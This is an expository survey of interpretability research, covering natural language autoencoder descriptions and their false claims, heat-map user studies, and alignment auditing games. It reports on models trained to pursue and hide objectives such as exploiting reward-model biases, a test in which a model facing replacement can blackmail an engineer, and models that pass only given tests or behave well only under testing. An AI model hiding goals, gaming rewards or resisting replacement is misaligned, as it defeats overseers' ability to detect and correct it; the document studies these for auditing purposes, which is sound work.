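In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has the chance to blackmail him. The NLA measured less awareness of being tested here than the model stated openly. Random sampling often missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and even the descriptions at neighboring tokens did not express it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model does not suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions and warn against treating a reading of 20% as a 20% belief.

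### Themes, details and repeated claims

The claims in a description that are easiest to check are those about the input text, and many of them are wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced a description with the correct theme but also a false claim that the passage named a particular chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA is right about 64% of the time on themes, 28% on named people and things, and 24% on other details. Most of its false claims are still related to the text in some way.

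Repetition is another guide to reliability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues found something similar by asking an oracle the same question ten times. On a Taboo task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers that at least eight of the ten samples agreed on, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Checking for agreement cannot catch errors that the verbalizer makes consistently, such as those based on a stereotype about a name.

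The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training, though one might expect it to fall, since a false claim should mislead the reconstructor. Deleting true claims from a description did raise the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy.

Independent tests on open models found worse results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of their claims. When Lek and colleagues trained three new NLAs with the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

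These percentages overstate how much is false. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so an accurate report of something the model was planning but had not yet written would count against the NLA. But many of the errors are clearly false claims. For example, one text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the text was about to give a real name, but it offered three invented ones.

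The descriptions still became more useful during training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model had to answer a question like "Who lent the book?" from the description alone. The measure was

log [p(right answer | matching description) / p(right answer | description of the other text)]

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores 0, because it fits both texts equally well. In the three new NLAs, the average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. So the descriptions were gaining specific, correct information along with invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise points out that a description with false claims can help a monitor pick the right account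 from several, if its true claims distinguish that account from the others.

### Is a good reconstruction evidence of a true description?

Zhang and Turner tested this by changing the warm start. They asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false, and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on them. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning and compared the result with a normal NLA. A language model judged how many of each NLA's claims about the text were accurate.

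| Warm start | FVE before | FVE after | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Before" and "after" mean before and after reinforcement learning. The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made accurate claims about ten times as often. In the normal NLA, accuracy fell as reconstruction improved.

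Part of the explanation is that a few true words can account for most of the reconstructor's accuracy. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA that learned from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also help if they follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of claim about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two subjects apart.

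The training removes some kinds of useless text. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the activation can survive. These experiments used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate, but its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so the comparison gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

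Šekrst and Geld explain that the score cannot do this because the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, and a description can do that without correctly stating what the activation does. Suppose that, in the three-unit network from earlier, the description of the activation on dog text, (1, 1, 1), is "text about dogs, which h1 will make the model continue". The reconstructor can produce that activation from the first three words, for a perfect FVE, although h1 has no effect on the output. The score would be the same if the description named h2 instead or left out the second clause.

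Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion experiment does not answer this objection, because every claim they deleted was about the input text. They say the results do not extend to claims about the model's thinking. Deleting false but related claims also raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that a claim helps the reconstructor when it is close to the right region of activation space, and that true claims do better mainly because they tend to be closest.

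It is hard to check reliably whether the reconstructor uses a claim. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changes a single claim to its opposite and measures how much the reconstruction worsens. If the edit accidentally changes anything else, the claim can appear several times more important than it is. Dingeto treats a claim's importance to the reconstruction as separate from whether it is true.

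Reconstruction can also fail to reward information that is true. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to output a single vector of length 1, and the smallest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to 0, so the error is 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" now helps. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller rise in unsupported claims.

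Bazzani and Mossing found that further training can make descriptions lose information that auditors want. Scores on all of their evaluations improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a suitable method for a maths problem the model had solved without written working. Details that help rebuild the vector had apparently replaced details useful to a reader.

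For the last 50 training steps, they also rewarded claims that a language model could verify from the text and penalized claims it could refute. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to concepts added by steering. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method can only teach the verbalizer to make accurate claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers about the model's unspoken reasoning to check claims against.

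The reconstructor sees only the description, so a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) means that the description depends on the activation and contains enough information to distinguish that activation from many others. This supports the description as a whole but gives little support to any one sentence, least of all a sentence about why the model did something.

NLA descriptions rarely state what caused a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of cases in which editing a prompt did or did not change a model's behaviour. In one, Gemma misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error. NLA descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for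 only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. AI agents predicted the effects of edits no better with NLAs, oracles or sparse autoencoders than from the transcript alone. The descriptions listed things the model might be representing, but the agents had to guess which ones affected its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the public announcement of the method, goes further than this evidence supports when it says that NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection" on a training task. The technical paper more carefully advises readers to look for themes and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is hardest to follow where the tool would be most valuable. Researchers can check a description of a planned rhyme by steering the model, but they have no record of a production model's hidden aims to compare a description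 with.

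## Do these summaries help people and AI auditors do their work?

Researchers can create such a record by training a hidden aim into a model, and then measure whether a tool helps an auditor find it. Similarly, in experiments with people, researchers give only some participants the summary and compare how well the two groups do a task. The result holds only for those users and that task, since a heat map that helps with one question about a model can be useless for another.

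### Predicting a classifier from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier, using 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, guessed its answers to seven new images, and repeated this twice more. Most groups also saw a heat map for every image they studied. Nobody saw one during the test, because a map could give the answer away. The score for each type of map, averaged over the three rounds, was

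utility = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without them

The researchers used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images showed its mistakes.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
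|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradient maps | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| A map computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was among the best maps for the huskies, where it raised accuracy in the last round from 63% to 84%, but not for the leaves. The plain gradient did as well as any map for the leaves, though it had barely helped with the huskies. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

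Colin and colleagues also scored each method on a common test of faithfulness, which deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Methods that did better on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Accuracy still seems to matter, since the map computed without the classifier helped nobody. The deletion test may be a poor measure of faithfulness, because its result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Either way, a developer choosing a heat map for users has little reason to pick the one that does best on this test.

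The fox result probably has a different cause. A heat map marks a region without showing what about it mattered. Someone who sees a fox's ears highlighted may conclude that the classifier responds to pointed ears, as a person might, but the map could look the same if it responded to their width at the base. This ambiguity hardly matters with huskies and wolves, because snow and grass look very different. The highlighted parts of the two foxes look very similar, and across all three tasks the maps helped less when the two classes' highlighted regions looked more alike.

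The husky task may also have been unusually well suited to heat maps. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic images in which the researchers knew exactly which features biased the classifier. The experiment tested two kinds of explanation other than heat maps, and neither helped people find those features.

### Feeling sure about a feature

People can also misjudge how well they have understood a summary. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed 377 people SAE features from six vision models. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic image and nine real images that activate it strongly, along with heat maps showing where it was active. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

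Participants were most confident about features of the model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, but they were worst at locating them. They scored 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best model. Their descriptions of DINOv2's features also agreed with one another least. Because average confidence varied little between models, this is only weak evidence of overconfidence, but it shows that users' understanding of a feature has to be tested and can't be judged by how confident they feel.

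The results of these tests depend on the baseline used. Earlier studies showed people examples that activated a feature strongly and weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. A later study replaced the strong examples with ones that activated the feature moderately, which carry almost no information about it. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the feature was *not* about. When scores were compared with these baselines instead of the 50% expected from guessing, the two models swapped places in the ranking.

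These experiments measure whether people can predict when a feature is active. Nobody had to use that knowledge to fix anything.

### Using attributions to decide what to steer

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers faults to fix in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first task, a word written across the picture made CLIP misclassify the object. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture of someone at work shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job.

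For each picture, participants saw a list of SAE features ranked by their contribution to the prediction, with a short description and example images for each feature. After participants had formed a view, they could use sliders to remove a feature or double its activity and watch the prediction change.

All eight participants corrected both errors. Two fixed the first error without identifying the responsible feature, and one of them had not noticed that the written word was the problem. That participant tried sliders and succeeded on the fourth attempt.

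People's reasons for trust changed once they had the sliders. Beforehand, the two who expressed strong trust said that the explanations were consistent and made sense. Afterwards, six based their trust on seeing the prediction respond to the sliders. Seven found the example images valuable, while four called the written descriptions confusing. Most tested a suspicion by removing a feature, and only two tried amplifying the right one. The interface may have encouraged removal, since it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

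The participants were fairly careful about what they claimed to have shown. Five mentioned limits to their causal claims without being asked, and three said that correcting a few pictures does not show that the same change would work on others. But only one understood what the slider did to the model, and several thought they were adjusting its weights.

The study had no comparison group without the feature list, and both errors were easy to spot in the pictures, so it can't show how much the attributions contributed. One participant asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. The study's more useful finding is that people could recover from a poor first guess by running a quick experiment.

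### A model with a hidden objective

An auditor's task is harder because nobody points out the error. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a test of this task, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test involves reward models, which imitate human ratings and produce scores that guide a language model's training. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study, which supposedly found that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

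The model also began to exploit the other five biases, and new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams who knew none of this then had to explain its odd behaviour.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
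| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Odd answers, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Odd answers, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never found it | over 70 |

Teams 2 and 3 got some of the model's odd answers by writing the first words of its reply, which led it to output information that it normally withheld. All three successful teams then found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text the teams had received.

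The teams differed in size and skill, so their times can't be used to rank the tools. Still, the 90-minute result looked like a striking success for SAEs. The researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors," checked which features were active, and read the training texts that activated them most. One of these features led directly to the invented documents.

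### Were the SAEs a search engine?

That procedure starts with a sentence and finds related texts, as a search engine does. Marks and colleagues therefore tried an ordinary search by meaning, giving the same sentence to a small model that measures how similar texts are. One of the invented documents was the 20th closest match, even though this search did not use the audited model. The SAE feature could have led to the documents just because they discuss AI systems behaving badly, whether or not the audited model connected them with its own behaviour.

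The auditor only needed the label to match the feature's activation well enough to lead to the right texts. The explanation came from the texts themselves.

Other results suggest that the SAEs contained something that a text search would miss. When the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model adds chocolate to a recipe, text search usually failed, but inspecting the active features could still work. One feature for reward-model bias was active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations, where a feature that only detected the topic would not be expected to be active. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether an auditor would have thought to look.

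### AI agents as auditors

Tools can be compared by having AI agents play the game many times, whereas human teams can play it only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with conversation, data-search and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that did not, which supports the search-engine worry.

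Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text only and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model graded the agent's final report. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. It could name the Oxford study, find the documents, or cite internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as reward-model bias. The researchers added the last option because the earlier grader had given such evidence too little credit. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

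Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and read descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

The SAE did not reliably help in any set-up. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA helped agents connect the behaviours to a common cause, but did not help them find more of the individual behaviours.

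Agents that could search the pretraining text did well without any interpretability tool. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they expected to find the fault there and spent most of their searches on it.

The NLA result is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, but weaker evidence that they were true of the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of the Oxford study, and it may have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, since the audited model had also learned whatever the copy had learned. An NLA built from the original Haiku, which was never trained on the documents, would help distinguish the two explanations.

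Two other features of the test probably make the tool look more useful than it is. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The audited model also had the problem the agents were looking for, so the win rates don't measure how often an agent with an NLA would report a problem in a model that doesn't have one.

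### Useful evidence that agents do not use

An audit of a single model may favour some tools by chance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

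| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Another model writes varied openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool needs no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. SAEs added little overall, but they helped with one group of models that opposed AI regulation, where features about AI governance raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8. Activation oracles raised them to 14.

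A tool's output often contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by having a language model judge each tool's output without an investigation. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing programs that pass only the given tests, and the SAE listed a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The label was accurate but named only a topic, so the agents still had to guess what the model was doing wrong within it.

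### When a wrong summary costs more than none

Colin and colleagues concluded from their heat-map experiment that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. Their evidence is thin, because the map computed without the classifier never scored far from 1, and each of its scores comes from about 30 people.

In AuditBench, models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these confessions instead of continuing with questions that would have worked. Because the agents had ten guesses, a false confession only wasted their time. An auditor who had to commit to one conclusion could have chosen the wrong one.

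Accurate information can also take up an auditor's time. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Across these two behaviours, agents succeeded 78 times with the summaries and 77 times without them.

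The harm a misleading summary does therefore depends on what its user would otherwise have done and how long a lead takes to check. Suppose an auditor has time to check five leads, and one in ten of their own ideas is right. If the leads are independent, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a tool whose leads are right one time in fifty, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10%. But if the tool's leads take a tenth as long to check, the auditor can try fifty of them, and the chance rises to 64%. The engineers who debugged CLIP could also check leads quickly, because a slider showed them within moments whether they had picked the right feature.

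This arithmetic assumes that checking a lead settles it. When an auditor cannot check a claim, such as one about an aim the model has never acted on, a convincing false summary can lead them to end the investigation with the wrong answer. Without a summary, the auditor would at least know that the question was still open.

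## Can an explanation be partly false and still explain?

A false summary can mislead an auditor, but scientists often explain things with models they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as tiny spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet the law helps explain why a heated balloon bursts. Philosophers of science disagree about what makes such an explanation acceptable, and their answers lead to different verdicts on interpretability summaries.

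### Matching the parts

Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that Ptolemy's astronomy described the paths of the planets across the night sky without explaining them. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, separate models that explain from models that only describe by proposing that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote the full version of this requirement, in which the model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organization, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.

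The argument for this requirement is that redescribing something does not explain it. Someone who asks why a pill causes sleep and is told that it has a "dormitive virtue" has learned only that the pill causes sleep. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use this example against models that leave out a system's internal workings. Some claims about features have the same fault. "Amplifying this feature makes the model write about tennis because the feature represents tennis" explains nothing if the only evidence that the feature represents tennis is that amplifying it has this effect.

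Siegel and Craver stress that a model need not include every detail of the mechanism, and that adding details does not automatically make it more explanatory. So "The output is the larger of h2 and h3" satisfies the requirement for the three-unit network, although it leaves out how the network computes either unit. But "The network writes about dogs when it reads about dogs" does not satisfy it, however well it predicts the output.

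Critics object that some good explanations in neuroscience do not depend on any particular mechanism. Many brain circuits divide a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons, an operation called normalization. Different circuits do this with different biological parts. Normalization is so common because it helps neurons use their limited range of responses efficiently, and a list of one circuit's parts would not explain why it is common. A defender of the mapping requirement can reply that this explains why the operation exists, whereas the requirement applies to explanations of how a circuit carries it out.

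Cao and Yamins, who ask whether artificial neural networks can explain the brain, add two conditions. First, an explanatory model must be "runnable", meaning that it can take new inputs and produce the behaviour in question. This requirement guards against leaving out something essential. Second, the map from model to brain may use the kinds of transformation that researchers need to map one animal's brain onto another's, since no two brains are alike.

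Their second condition suggests a limit on how flexible a map from a network to an algorithm may be, a question Sutter and colleagues left open. Researchers could allow only the kinds of map needed to match two copies of a language model trained from different random starts. This limit would not depend on the explanation being tested.

### Saying what would change

James Woodward's theory of explanation, interventionism, does not ask for a description of the inner parts. An explanation has to say what would have been different if something else had been different. A factor is a cause if changing it, and leaving the rest of the system as it was, changes the outcome. Such an explanation can be very coarse. The gas law is

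pV = nRT

where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If someone heats a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure, its volume grows by 10%. The law says so without mentioning a single molecule.

The ideal gas law is also accurate only within a range, and physicists know roughly where it stops working and why. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure within 1% of that from the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the molecules. For the same gas at the same temperature in a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 22.1.

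A falling barometer reading predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. But nobody can prevent a storm by pushing the needle back up, and Siegel and Craver note that the storm would come even if someone destroyed every barometer. The reading can be accurate and still give no information about what would stop the storm. The gas law, by contrast, misdescribes the molecules but correctly predicts the result of heating the gas.

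Siegel and Craver accept that the gas law explains why a balloon popped when its owner heated it with a hair dryer. They deny that it explains why gases expand when heated, because the law only restates that fact mathematically. Similarly, "someone amplified the tennis feature" can explain why a model once named tennis as its favourite sport, but not why amplifying that feature has this effect. Siegel and Craver regard explanations of single events and explanations of general patterns as complementary, and several defenders of the mapping requirement accept Woodward's account of the first kind.

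Interventionism also requires changing one thing at a time, which is hard in a neural network. For example, steering with a feature that has close neighbours partly adds those neighbours too. A claim about "the effect of this feature" may therefore describe the effect of several changes at once.

### Falsehoods that help

The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that known falsehoods, or idealizations, can themselves help people understand, although those in the gas law may only keep the equation simple. One of Potochnik's examples is vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a game in which refusing to help is better in a single round but mutual help is better over many rounds. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually. These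 differences affect how the bats' behaviour evolves, but including them would make the long-term benefit of sharing harder to see.

Other philosophers reply that the false assumptions only make the model convenient, and all the understanding comes from what it gets right. Someone deciding whether to trust a summary doesn't have to settle this, since both sides accept that a model with false parts can convey understanding.

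Fleisher (2022) applied the idea to explanations of AI. Critics had argued that a simple explanation of a complex model must be misleading, because it works differently from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replied that both are true of the gas law. The main example is LIME, a method that alters an input many times, records the model's answers, and fits a linear equation to them, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. The equation misrepresents a nonlinear network, but it is simple, it flags unimportant inputs by setting their influence to zero, and it draws attention to small changes that a user could make. Fleisher considers these signs of an idealization rather than a mere mistake, provided that the explanation also predicts the model well.

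This defence works only if the falsehood is harmless for the user's purpose and the user recognizes it. The spam filter that gives a point for "prize" or "urgent", up to one point in all, shows how much the purpose matters. Fitting a linear equation to the four possible messages, with equal weights for simplicity, gives

score = 0.25 + 0.5 (if "prize" is present) + 0.5 (if "urgent" is present)

| Message contains | Filter's score | Equation's score |
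|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0.25 |
| One of the words | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both words | 1 | 1.25 |

A user can correctly learn from the equation that the filter responds to both words. But the equation would mislead a sender who has used both words in a message and wants to know whether to delete "prize". According to the equation, deleting it would lower the score by half a point, but the actual score would not change.

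*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the second condition explicit. It argues that an approximate explanation keeps its value if users maintain "awareness of departure", meaning that they know where and how it differs from the truth. Physicists have this awareness about the gas law, but readers of a natural language autoencoder's description mostly lack it because the description's false claims look like its true ones. The advice to trust themes more than details helps a little, since errors are more common in the details, but readers still can't tell which claims are wrong.

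Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has never required strict truth, and aims to distinguish idealizations from deceptive explanations. An invented name in a description of an activation is not an idealization by Fleisher's signs, because nobody introduced it deliberately and it neither simplifies the account nor isolates a pattern. The success of the gas law therefore does not justify this kind of confabulation.

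### Goals that need no explanation

Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. Words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether a technique has achieved interpretability. People also usually want interpretability for some further purpose, which they can often achieve by other means. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its loan model treats men and women differently can change the sex on each application and compare the decisions.

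Fleisher answers the complaint about vagueness by defining a model as interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough. But this definition does not show that anyone needs to understand the model. Several results already described favour Krishnan's view. Prompting beat every form of steering in AxBench, and the most helpful tool in AuditBench did not use the model's internals.

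In both benchmarks, however, the researchers could check success from the model's behaviour or already knew the answer. The bank's test works because the bank can produce the cases it cares about. A developer who suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects a test cannot do this, since every case the developer produces is a test. Krishnan's argument covers many of the goals people have for interpretability, but detecting such a model from outputs alone is much harder.

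### Leaving out detail without getting it wrong

Omitting a fact is different from stating a falsehood. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, allows an account to omit almost everything about a network. It pairs the account's variables with parts of the network, as Kaplan and Craver require, and judges the pairing by what happens when someone changes those variables and parts, as Woodward's theory does.

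The three-unit network can be described with a single variable, D, which is 1 for text about dogs and 0 for other text. In this account, the output equals D. If D corresponds to h2 alone, the account is only 75% accurate on swaps, because it ignores h3. If D corresponds to h2 and h3 together, and the experimenter always swaps both, the account is right every time, even though it leaves out h1 and the fact that two units are involved. Temperature similarly stands for the motion of an enormous number of molecules, none of which has a temperature of its own.

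This account makes no prediction about changing h2 alone. Using it to predict the result of that change goes beyond what the test supports, like applying the ideal gas law to a highly compressed gas.

An exact abstraction can be incomplete, but it can't be wrong about any intervention it covers. Researchers can relax this requirement by accepting an accuracy below 100%, which allows partly false accounts. A user can't judge from the accuracy figure alone whether such an account is safe to use, because the errors may fall on the changes the user plans to make. The 75% accurate account, for example, is safe for someone who wants to add dogs to a text but not for someone who wants to remove them.

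Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. To count as mechanistic interpretability, an explanation must concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in it, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be open to refutation. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. By their formal definition, an explanation has the second to the extent that, at every layer,

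activations given by the explanation ≈ activations of the model

for inputs from a stated distribution.

The toy network shows a gap in this definition. The account "all three units are 1 on dog text and 0 otherwise, and the output equals h2" gives the right value for every unit and output on natural text, so it is perfectly faithful by the definition. But the account implies that removing h2 would stop the network from writing about dogs, which is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere in the paper that the causal structure has to be faithful too. To capture that, the definition would also have to compare the account with the model under interventions.

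Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has one ideal explanation, expressed in terms of the structures the model has learned. Even if they are right, Méloux and colleagues' search suggests that existing tests may be unable to identify it. In practice, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not insist on the ideal explanation, because the right level of precision depends on what the user wants to do. They quote a saying that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and add that how to measure precision also depends on the user's goals.

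### True of the model, false of the world

An explanation can also describe a model accurately but mislead people about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image, and researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between images. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

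Better testing would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that a network responds to how patients are positioned, and that every available hospital positions sick patients differently from healthy ones. Ordinary data could not distinguish this network from one that detects the disease. Telling them apart would require an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which someone would have to create deliberately.

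Oh and Jin argue that the gap remains even if the model makes no errors. Reliability tests compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines how the phenomenon works, so two models with the same outputs and different internal structures can both pass. The explanation can suggest how the phenomenon might work, but showing that it does work that way requires outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon.

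The same argument applies to attribution graphs, which describe a substitute for the model. Olah's memorised feature, for instance, existed only in the substitute. Outside evidence is easier to get for these graphs than in medicine, because an experimenter can change any part of the original network and run it again.

### Is a feature label a gas law or a barometer?

The evidence for a newly written feature label shows what the feature's activity correlates with, not what it causes, much as a barometer reading correlates with the weather without affecting it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. First, the activation must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task. Third, inserting the activation where it does not belong must tend to make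 the model treat the input as having the property. The usual labelling procedure tests only the first condition.

Some features seem to fail the other two, such as the unit h1 and the pigeon feature that never made the model name a pigeon. The "references to coffee" feature that is active on "coffin" does affect the output, but its label misstates what it responds to.

Other features, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's anti-abortion feature and the clearest of Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange features, are more like the gas law. Their labels leave out nearly everything about the model, yet someone can use them to change its output predictably.

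Even these labels are less informative than the gas law, which gives the direction and size of an effect. A label usually gives only a subject, and the feature labeled "gender bias awareness" turned out to increase measured gender bias. Physicists can also use molecular theory to predict when the law will fail, whereas people who steer models find the limits by trial and error. For example, users could not have predicted from the label "AI self-disclaimer" that amplifying the Qwen feature would reduce disclaimers.

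A label that has passed steering tests is similar to the rule Robert Boyle found in the seventeenth century relating the pressure of air to its volume. Boyle could depend on the rule for the pressures he had tried, long before molecular theory explained why it held and where it would break down.

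## Which uses need a summary that matches the mechanism?

A rule like Boyle's law is safe to use within the range where it was tested. People who use interpretability summaries differ in how far they go beyond the range where the summaries were tested, so they need different kinds of match between summary and mechanism.

| Use | Match needed | What can replace it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
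| Suggesting hypotheses | None, though a match in activation helps | A separate test of each hypothesis | The test fails |
| Steering with checked results | Effect | Trying many candidates and keeping those that work | The steered text is wrong |
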